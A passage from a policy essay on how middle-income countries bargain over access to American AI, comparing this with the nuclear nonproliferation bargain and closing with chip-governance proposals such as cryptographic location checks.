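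Krishnan returned with an assurance that Washington would not cut off access after providing it, but added that India would have to see how this worked in practice. In Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*, Jacob Helberg promises only a gradual approach to releasing Anthropic's models to trusted partners. An oral promise with no notice period gives India little protection, although Washington could expect embarrassing publicity if it broke the promise soon.

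Some Indians want to rely less on such promises. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports proposals for a $5 billion annual fund and calls to use open-source models. Three years of the fund would cost as much as Google's hub alone, so India could afford useful national models but would struggle to match frontier models.

India therefore bargained and joined, but also began preparing in case membership brought less than it hoped. India isn't on the published list of WAICO founders, and its border dispute with China makes it reluctant to rely heavily on Chinese AI. Without that dispute, Washington might have had to offer India more to join.

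### The Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates has money, energy and a government that can approve large projects quickly. In return, Washington most wanted it to distance itself from China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in April 2024, G42 sold its Chinese shareholdings and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. The UAE then reached a chip agreement with the United States in May 2025 and later joined Pax Silica.

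The UAE also adapted to the coalition's rules. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) describes a framework that G42 announced in February 2026 to meet Pax Silica's compliance demands. The UAE began as a recipient but is trying to become a supplier, and the joint statement of June 2026 includes a plan to explore exporting AI systems together. UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* records that the UAE held separate meetings with India, the Philippines, Costa Rica and others.

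But the Emirates kept their ties to China. The Carnegie Endowment notes that they increasingly work with China on their AI capacity, and an Emirati university built its K2 Think model on one of Alibaba's open-weight models. The Emirates also belong to BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. The United States may have needed only to get Chinese equipment out of the most sensitive data centres, which it did.

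Saudi Arabia took a similar route through Humain, the state-backed AI company it set up in May 2025. That November the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, with security and reporting requirements. American conditions on hardware did not stop the state oil company, Aramco, from using Chinese software; it said it was running DeepSeek's model in its own data centre.

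### Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia's main leverage is nickel. In 2020 it banned exports of raw ore, and foreign companies, mostly Chinese, built smelters there to get the metal. In July 2025 the United States agreed to lower a threatened tariff on Indonesian goods from 32 to 19 percent. In return, Indonesia said it would remove restrictions on exports of critical minerals to the United States, among other concessions.

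Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025 and became a founding member of WAICO in 2026. It stayed out of Pax Silica but, according to Mondaq, seems to have separate arrangements with American organisations. Staying out has done it little harm so far, since Washington imposed chip-licensing requirements in November 2026 on both Indonesia and Singapore, which is a member.

Malaysia has tried harder to satisfy both the United States and China. American cloud companies and China's ByteDance have invested in its data centres. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Two months later Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips, which helped Washington act against smuggling. It was later listed among WAICO's founders.

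Malaysia backed down when a Chinese purchase threatened its supply of American chips, but otherwise kept dealing with both countries. The American cloud rule of November 2026 makes this harder, because a data centre in Malaysia may now need a US licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Malaysian operators would have to give up some of their best customers to keep their chips, which is a much bigger request than signing a declaration.

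### Brazil and Kenya

Brazil's big market, plentiful renewable electricity and rare earth reserves, which are among the world's largest, should put it in a good position to bargain, but politics made bargaining difficult. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva refused to interfere with the courts.

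Lula's government had already adopted a national AI plan worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) for 2024 to 2028. It includes a supercomputer and models trained in Portuguese. Joining WAICO gave Brazil another partner, but it still buys American technology. Argentina's choice of Pax Silica probably has more to do with its president's close alliance with Trump than with any difference between what Argentina and Brazil need from AI.

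Kenya has much less money and has accepted projects from whoever will pay for them. It has the Huawei data centre at Konza, and Microsoft and G42 planned another, geothermal-powered one as part of their $1 billion initiative. Kenya took part in the G7 summit in June 2026 as a partner country and, if the published list is right, became a founder of WAICO a month later.

Kenya's institutions can limit what its president promises. In December 2025, Kenya signed an agreement with the United States to receive health funding in exchange for commitments that included sharing some health data. Within days, the High Court suspended the data-sharing part after a consumer group objected. An entente that offered medical AI in exchange for patient data could face the same challenge. Courts that can block such terms help make a country democratic, but they also make its promises less reliable.

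### Seeking a vote

Many of these governments also want a say in the rules, which no supplier of chips has offered them. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance, calling for a central role for the United Nations, respect for each country's laws, and help for developing countries to build capacity. India and the United Arab Emirates endorsed it, then joined Pax Silica within eight months. Washington could tolerate this because the statement did not commit anyone to refuse American technology.

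The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and invited all 193 member states. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Submissions were voluntary and rich governments sent them too, so they aren't a representative sample of opinion in the Global South. But they do suggest that O'Keefe and Belfield, who make safety regulation a condition of receiving benefits, are asking for something many governments rank below the benefits themselves.

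A new 40-member scientific panel presented its first report at the dialogue. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. It also argues that the AI divide comes from unequal ability to influence how AI is developed, as well as unequal access to it. If so, cheap subscriptions would close only part of the divide.

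The General Assembly had approved the panel's members that February by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, which suggests that Washington cannot count on its own coalition when it opposes a UN role. The vote is poor evidence that the Global South prefers China, because those allies voted the same way and dozens of countries did not vote.

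The Geneva dialogue still gives states little power over AI, because it can't order an AI company or a government to do anything. As of July, it had a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Even so, some participants in the Brookings discussion called it the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance.

### What surveys show

The Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries in spring 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Respondents in many countries trusted their own government more, and in India 89 percent trusted theirs. The samples were nationally representative, but the survey covered nine middle-income countries and no low-income ones. Trusting a government to regulate AI is also different from wanting to buy AI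 from it.

Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute asks respondents which side Southeast Asia should choose if it has to align with China or the United States. China led narrowly in 2024 with 50.5 percent, but the United States led in 2025 with 52.3 percent. About seven in ten Indonesian and Malaysian respondents chose China in 2025, while a large majority of Filipino respondents chose the United States.

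The institute surveys around 2,000 academics, officials, businesspeople and others who follow regional affairs, so the results do not show what the public thinks. The question also isn't about AI, and respondents have to make a choice that their governments have worked hard to avoid. The regional average is close to an even split, but national results differ widely, and an entente would have to win over each country separately.

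### Vaccines and the democracy condition

Leaders of poor countries who are promised a share of AI's benefits will probably remember COVID-19. Rich countries ordered far more vaccine than they needed while COVAX, the international scheme for sharing doses, waited for supplies. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to waive patents on vaccines and treatments. Its members took until June 2022 to reach an agreement, and the measure they adopted was much narrower.

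India's own record is mixed. It was the main supplier to COVAX but stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, when infections surged at home. In a post reproduced by narendramodi.in (2026), Modi cites the pandemic as proof of what countries can achieve together. Governments that didn't receive the doses they ordered may disagree. Even a sympathetic supplier is likely to put its own people first in an emergency.

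AI is easier to share than vaccines in one respect, because millions of people can use the same model, while a dose given in London can't also be given in Lusaka. Access is still limited if there are too few chips to run the model, or if the supplier decides that foreign use is dangerous. The US government stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 because it considered their use dangerous.

The democracy condition creates a different grievance. The Diffusion Rule put India and Brazil, two of the world's largest democracies, in the same group as the Gulf monarchies. Washington then gave the Emirates an unusually large chip deal, and Pax Silica accepted Qatar and Kazakhstan. A Brazilian official could reasonably conclude that Washington rewards money and usefulness, and cites democracy when it wants a reason to refuse.

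American policy has mostly dropped the condition, so the objection applies more to Amodei's plans than to Pax Silica. Amodei could reply that standards on AI-powered repression would be fairer, because they apply to conduct and would bind the United States too. To convince anyone, the coalition would have to turn away a rich monarchy that failed to meet those standards, or criticise a core member, and it has done neither.

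### Whether revocable access beats no access

The best reply to this distrust is that a benefit can be worth having even if the provider may later withdraw it. The US State Department, for example, estimates that its main programme against HIV has saved more than 25 million lives since 2003. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and clinics in several African countries lost staff and supplies within days. The freeze did great harm, but those countries were still right to accept the treatment.

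Rwanda, a low-income country, can make the same calculation about AI. In February 2026 Anthropic signed a three-year agreement with the Rwandan government covering health, education and public services. Suppose a service like this costs Rwanda 4 units to introduce and brings 3 units of benefit a year, and suddenly losing it would do 2 units of damage. If the chance of losing it each year is 20 percent, the service will last five years on average, and Rwanda's average net gain will be 15 − 4 − 2 = 9 units. The service is worth introducing as long as the yearly chance of losing it is below 50 percent.

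The numbers are invented, but the real risk for basic services looks well below 50 percent. The June 2026 order covered Anthropic's two newest models, so a clinic using an older one would have had no reason to stop, and the public version returned in less than three weeks. Washington also has no obvious security reason to cut off a Rwandan maternity clinic.

Rwanda could also run a Chinese open-weight model, though this would take more work and might give worse results. If Rwanda can keep that model as a backup, a revocable American service still makes sense, because a cut-off would do less damage. If the coalition requires Rwanda to reject Chinese technology, it removes the backup and makes its own service riskier to accept. Rwanda should probably accept the American service but refuse any requirement to use it exclusively.

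According to Tanner and colleagues, 2.2 billion people are still offline. They would gain more from power lines or mobile coverage, which a donor cannot easily take back.

### A coalition of middle powers

Some governments would rather rely on each other. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together and warned that countries without a seat at the table end up on the menu. Canada has a particular reason to worry because Pax Silica excludes it. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics object to the exclusion of Canada and Mexico, but he still considers the initiative the best-placed grouping of its kind.

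The most ambitious proposals would have middle powers train frontier models together. Supporters often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share costs and results, or Airbus, which let European companies compete with Boeing by combining their work. This would be hard because, according to the UN panel's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have about 10 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and the United States has 7.5 times as much. Under the rough formula used earlier for China, a perfectly united group would be about 23 months behind the United States. That formula overestimated China's lag, so the group might do better, but it probably would not be perfectly united.

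The members would also want different things. France and South Korea have AI companies to promote, while Kenya mostly needs cheap services. The United Arab Emirates already has a good deal with Washington and might prefer not to risk it. Any member could leave the group for a private offer, as in Nordhaus's example of three countries dividing a gain.

Pooling their purchases would be much easier. A group including India, Brazil, Indonesia and several African countries could ask every supplier for the same contract, which would require a year's notice before a cut-off and allow them to use other suppliers. The group could also share the cost of adapting open-weight models to local languages. The New Delhi summit created a voluntary platform for spreading successful uses of AI between countries, which could be a modest start.

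A common contract might suit Washington too. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that American officials have the capacity to negotiate dozens of separate chip deals, and the Biden administration spent months helping to arrange the one between Microsoft and G42. American companies would probably accept a notice period to win so many customers at once, at least for ordinary models. They would find a ban on exclusivity harder to grant, because one of Washington's main aims in the exchange is to keep Chinese suppliers out.

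## What the nuclear nonproliferation bargain traded and achieved

Many of the governments now weighing an offer of AI are already part of a similar bargain over nuclear technology. Since 1970, most countries have given up the right to build nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers have promised them peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s, but that was only a guess, so we can't infer from the gap how much restraint the bargain caused.

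### Atoms for Peace

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* of December 1953, Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the American monopoly on atomic weapons was over and that knowledge of them would eventually spread, possibly to every country. He proposed that the leading governments, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency, which would store it and distribute it for farming, medicine and above all electricity in "power-starved areas". Governments could then no longer use that material for bombs. Eisenhower thought the plan could start small, without waiting for governments to agree on worldwide inspections.

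The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became much of a fuel bank because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. The United States signed agreements with dozens of countries, trained their scientists and supplied research reactors. India received heavy water for a reactor that Canada had provided. South Korea got its first research reactor in 1962, and Iran got one in 1967. All three later worked on nuclear weapons, though Iran denies having done so.

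In a 1957 report quoted in Miller (2017), *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the US National Security Council expected American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology to make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. But countries supplying this technology seem to have chosen recipients mostly for other reasons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that they favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and found very little evidence that nonproliferation guided their choices.

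### The terms of the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member must forgo nuclear weapons. The main duties listed below come from the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

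| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | How precise it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Give nobody nuclear weapons, and help no non-nuclear state to get them | Precise |
| II | Non-nuclear states | Neither make nuclear weapons nor accept them | Precise |
| III | Non-nuclear states, and all exporters | Accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material; export such material and specialised equipment only under safeguards | Precise, with inspectors to check |
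| IV | All members | Respect the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of technology | No amounts or timetable |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | No deadline or inspectors |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors could check whether the non-nuclear states kept their promises, while the nuclear powers could much more easily put off keeping theirs. The non-nuclear states had some protection because any member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The treaty also came up for renewal after 25 years, which gave them a chance to withhold their consent if the nuclear powers had done too little to keep their promises.

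Article IV also left a gap that governments have argued about ever since. It does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, two civilian technologies that can produce material for bombs. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that fuels reactors, and further enrichment produces weapons material. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. A treaty member can therefore legally come close to having a bomb as long as its facilities are under safeguards.

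Safeguards are largely a form of accounting. A government declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check its records using measurements, seals and cameras. For the first two decades, inspectors mostly looked at what governments declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, took advantage of this and acquired enrichment technology almost unnoticed after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapons capability when the Gulf War led to the end of the programme in 1991. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to undeclared activities, but signing it is voluntary.

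### Protection and pressure outside the treaty

The NPT lists no penalties and promises no country military protection. Several countries that could easily have built a bomb, including West Germany and Japan, already had American protection through their alliances. They therefore had less reason to want their own weapons, and they risked losing that protection if they tried to get them. The Soviet Union controlled its clients' nuclear programmes partly through fuel supplies. Countries outside these alliances had much weaker assurances. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised in 1994 to respect its borders, but Russia later invaded.

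Supplier controls developed mainly after India's nuclear test in 1974. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to agree on rules for nuclear trade. In 1978 the United States began requiring its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The NSG adopted the same condition in 1992. Under laws passed in the late 1970s, the United States also threatened to cut off aid to countries that bought or sold enrichment or reprocessing technology outside these rules.

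### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Atoms for Peace may have helped some countries to build weapons. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Spreading Temptation*, using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, particularly if they also faced a security threat. The link held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

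The journal published replies the following year in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One difficulty with the finding is that a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help first, so the wish for weapons could explain both the agreements and the later programme. The finding also draws on 2,000 agreements that cover very different kinds of help. Kroenig's book, *Exporting the Bomb*, concentrates on sensitive assistance, meaning bomb designs and enrichment or reprocessing technology. If most of the danger comes from these, a supplier could share much else fairly safely.

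In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps countries with projects such as cancer treatment, pest control and water management, and sometimes with the nuclear fuel cycle. They found that countries receiving fuel-cycle help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The finding does not implicate the programme's medical projects, but it suggests that aid from an international agency carried some of the same risk as aid from national suppliers, even though the agency's job included preventing the spread of weapons.

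Miller tested the narrower claim that nuclear power programmes lead to weapons programmes. Twenty-eight countries built, started or inherited power reactors between 1945 and 2009 without pursuing weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons from 1954 onwards, only five had started a power programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

He then compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. In countries with a working power reactor, the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.17 percent, compared with 0.25 percent elsewhere. When he also counted reactors under construction, the chances were 0.51 percent and 0.20 percent. These percentages are based on very few events. The 0.51 percent figure comes from four countries, one of which was Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began.

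Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to build reactors and more able to build bombs, so Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which accounted for such differences. He found no clear effect of nuclear power on the pursuit of weapons in any of them, and seven of the nine estimates were negative. Among countries that pursued weapons, those with power programmes were not much more likely to succeed (four of nine) than those without (three of eight). With so few cases, he could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

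Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a reactor. These countries could gain training and contacts without becoming dependent on anyone for fuel. A country that runs power reactors has more to lose. At the time of Miller's study, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to the NSG. A power programme also gives foreign intelligence agencies more to watch. Miller therefore thinks suppliers' precautions weakened the link between nuclear energy and weapons.

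### Whether the treaty and sanctions restrained anyone

NPT members have started far fewer nuclear weapons programmes than non-members, but this may partly reflect which countries chose to join. A country that never wanted a bomb loses little by joining, while one that wants a bomb may stay out. In 2016, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each government was to make treaty commitments in general, then comparing members with non-members that had similar preferences. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence that joining mattered, although the method can't capture every private reason a government had for joining, and it doesn't show which part of the treaty restrained members.

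In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring countries from starting weapons programmes. A government that depends heavily on the United States will not start one if it expects sanctions, so none are imposed. The countries that go ahead are mostly isolated ones with little to lose, which is why sanctions appear to fail almost every time they are used. In a global sample from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that sanctions had deterred new programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, but had not stopped existing ones.

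In 2015, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the regime as collusion between the superpowers rather than mainly an exchange between countries with and without the bomb. During the early Cold War, each superpower could gain by letting its own friends arm, but both lost if everyone did. The NPT let them coordinate, much as two companies might agree not to undercut each other. On this view, the promises in Articles IV and VI mattered less than the fact that a country seeking a bomb could no longer count on either superpower to tolerate it.

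Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives more weight to American persuasion in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022). She argues that countries closely tied to the American-led order accepted new nonproliferation commitments fairly readily, while Washington needed stronger inducements or pressure to bring others along. Her account fits Miller's finding about dependence. It also raises a difficulty for the collusion argument, because the regime kept adding rules after the Soviet Union collapsed.

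### India

India used a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States to make plutonium, and tested a nuclear device in May 1974. It had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion. Canada rejected that description, though the idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion was less strange then than it sounds now. Article V of the NPT promised non-nuclear members the benefits of such explosions.

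India had never joined the NPT, so it had not broken the treaty, but suppliers gradually cut it off from most nuclear trade. When it tested again in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them within about three years. By then Washington wanted India as a partner, partly because of China. In 2008 the United States persuaded the NSG to exempt India from the rule that customers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The group decides by consensus, and reluctant members such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand gave way under heavy pressure. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and to continue its voluntary halt on testing. It kept its weapons and the reactors it reserved for military use.

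The exemption helped by bringing more of India's reactors under inspection, but it also gave a country outside the treaty much of the trade that members had accepted restrictions to get. India's choice had limited its access to that trade for more than three decades, which was a substantial penalty. The penalty ended because India became more useful to Washington, and a less important country could not have counted on the same treatment.

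### South Korea

South Korea began exploring nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, when it had reason to doubt American protection. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops, and President Park Chung-hee feared that the rest would follow. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, while the programme was still under way.

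Even after ratification, American officials still warned that the reprocessing plant would endanger support for South Korea's nuclear power programme and the wider security relationship. They also pressed France, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976, though some weapons work probably continued for a few years. Similar pressure held back Taiwan.

South Korea gave up the plant because it needed American troops, money and reactors. That dependence gave the United States leverage over the programme, but doubts about American protection had helped start the programme. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, concludes that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a weapons programme than to stop one already under way. He also thinks that American coercion did less than people often assume, and that an ally's economic and technological dependence was the most effective source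 of leverage once a programme had begun.

South Korea received the peaceful benefits. It now builds reactors for export and is one of five main supplier countries. But the agreement is not fully settled. Surveys in 2025 found that about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In November 2025, Washington agreed to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, although in the 1970s it had threatened the alliance to prevent reprocessing there.

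### Iran

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and later built enrichment plants that it did not declare. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, it agreed to keep only a small enrichment programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, well below the roughly 90 percent usual for weapons, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and accept unusually close inspections.

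The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to these limits until the United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018. Iran stayed within them for another year, then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, and in September European governments brought back the UN sanctions that the agreement had lifted.

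The United States and Israel began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026. In May, the American delegate to the NPT Review Conference said that Iran was still refusing inspectors access and information, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon considerably, but it left inspectors less able to tell how close Iran was to having one.

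Safeguarded nuclear sites had been bombed before Iran's were. An introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that many of the nuclear programmes that states have attacked were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. Inspections therefore do not protect a country from attack if its enemies distrust its intentions. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found that states were more likely to attack a programme when they thought its owner might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

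The 2015 agreement with Iran is the closest parallel to the commitment problem described earlier. Its defenders are right that the limits held while both sides complied, and its critics are right that several limits would have expired after 10 or 15 years, leaving Iran free to build a much larger programme. The agreement collapsed long before then, so nobody could see what Iran would have done when those limits ended.

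Other governments may also compare Iran with North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has not been attacked since. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader. These cases make it harder to persuade a frightened government to give up a bomb, although neither proves that having one guarantees safety.

### Grievances over Articles IV and VI

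Complaints about Article IV come mainly from countries that want enrichment or reprocessing, or fear losing the option. They argue that the right to peaceful technology has no exception for either, and that suppliers later added one among themselves. Iran Daily, an Iranian government newspaper, objects that non-nuclear states have been distrusted when they pursued peaceful technology. Iran's record of undeclared nuclear work explains much of that distrust. But Brazil and other governments with better records also resent tighter rules, particularly after suppliers exempted India.

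Poorer members also complain that Article IV promised the "fullest possible exchange" but set aside no money for it. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund depends on voluntary contributions and receives roughly €100 million a year. That pays for useful projects, but it averages well under €1 million for each of the roughly 150 countries and territories it supports. Most of the benefit promised by Article IV has gone to countries that could afford to buy reactors.

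Article VI has a mixed record. The world's stockpile of nuclear weapons fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, mostly because the Cold War ended and the United States and Russia agreed on cuts. But New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. China is expanding its arsenal, and all five nuclear-weapon states are modernising theirs.

The non-nuclear states gave up much of their leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely. In return, the nuclear powers supported a ban on all nuclear tests and efforts to create a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The test ban has not taken effect, partly because the United States has never ratified it, and the zone has not been created. The NPT has no further renewal date, so members that feel cheated can complain or leave but cannot let it lapse.

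### The 2026 Review Conference

Members review the treaty every five years, though the pandemic delayed one meeting. In April and May 2026, they met in New York and failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three consecutive failures had never happened before. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over the Middle East, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupied.

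The immediate obstacle to consensus at the 2026 review conference was a sentence stating that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on criticising Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its safeguarded sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward.

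Even with agreement on that sentence, the document would have been weak. The draft had shrunk from 13 pages to eight, and the five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific commitments from it. According to the United Nations account, the deleted or weakened language covered the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, a halt to producing material for bombs, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the Iran war and the five states' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

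The non-nuclear states won one point when the large majority of members kept support for the test ban in the draft, despite a US attempt to remove it. Afterwards Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned those states against assuming that others would keep their side of the treaty regardless of whether the nuclear powers kept theirs. All existing obligations remain in force, and the next review is due in 2031.

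### Benefits, protection or threats

So far her warning has not come true. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. If promises of peaceful technology and disarmament had kept the other members in, more of them should have left as the disappointments added up. The promises do not seem to have been the main reason for restraint, though they probably helped governments defend the treaty at home, and the 1995 extension might have failed without new ones.

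American protection, and the threat of losing it, probably did the most to keep U.S. allies from building nuclear weapons. Protection mattered more than the number of alliances suggests, because these allies included several of the countries best able to build a bomb. Civilian nuclear technology helped mainly by making countries dependent on their suppliers. Washington could withhold reactors and loans from South Korea, for example, but a supplier that had already provided training had little left to withdraw.

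Threats were much less effective against governments that depended little on the United States, or cared more about the weapon than about what they would lose. India accepted decades of restricted trade, and North Korea accepted near-total isolation. Iran agreed to limits under heavy sanctions, but only in exchange for relief, and it kept to them for about a year after the United States withdrew that relief.

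Many countries have stayed in the treaty despite having no American protection and no interest in nuclear power. Most of them never wanted a bomb, and they gain confidence that their neighbours are not building one, a benefit the nuclear powers do not have to supply. Argentina and Brazil both ran secretive nuclear programmes until the 1980s. Since 1991 a joint agency has sent each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear plants.

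## Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Proposals for governing AI borrow heavily from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to know which successful nuclear policies would not work for AI.

| Feature | Nuclear bargain | AI entente |
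|---|---|---|
| Controlled input | Enriched uranium and plutonium; 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item of controlled equipment | Advanced chips and the machines that make them; one to three suppliers at many stages |
| Separating civil and military uses | Difficult, but inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium | Very difficult for a general-purpose model; easier for the size of a data centre |
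| Ownership | Governments own the weapons and license the reactors | Private companies own most frontier models and the chips that run them |
| Speed of change | A bomb designed in 1945 could still destroy a city | The best models lose their lead within months |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost |
| Detecting a violation | Radiation, records of material, inspections | Large data centres are visible; smuggled chips and stolen weights are hard to find |
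| What the recipient gives up | Nuclear weapons | Anything from lax regulation to a frontier programme, depending on the condition |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material. But a chip can respond to a signal, which uranium can't, and Belfield describes a location check that uses this. An inspector sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip 8,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claims would add at least 53 milliseconds to the round trip. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, though a slow one may only mean that the network is congested.

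Belfield also proposes a registry of state-of-the-art chips, which could start with reports from only six companies. Some chips might need a regularly renewed certificate to keep working. The supplier could then disable a smuggled shipment, but also shut down an honest customer's data centre. Under another design, chips would not start a large training run until several parties had approved it. If the coalition's own chips had the same lock, recipients would have a veto that Washington could not simply ignore.

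### A weapon or a source of growth

A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its reactors, but giving up frontier AI may mean losing a source of growth. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to nuclear models partly because AI is useful throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

Most recipients could never have trained a frontier model, though, so they give up little by promising not to train one. They also stand to gain more from AI than most of them could from reactors, because every ministry and business can use it.

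The joining condition shows how AI's wide usefulness affects different states. In its starting case, a state that puts p at 0.5 is just willing to join, because joining and refusing are both worth 4. If AI became twice as useful, doubling both the promised benefits and the cost of compliance, joining would be worth 6 to that state. For a state that would have to give up its own frontier programme, the value of joining would fall from −5 to −12. The bargain therefore becomes more attractive to countries that only use AI and less attractive to those that build it. But open-weight models would also become more useful, and if that doubled the value of refusing from 4 to 8, even the first state would refuse.

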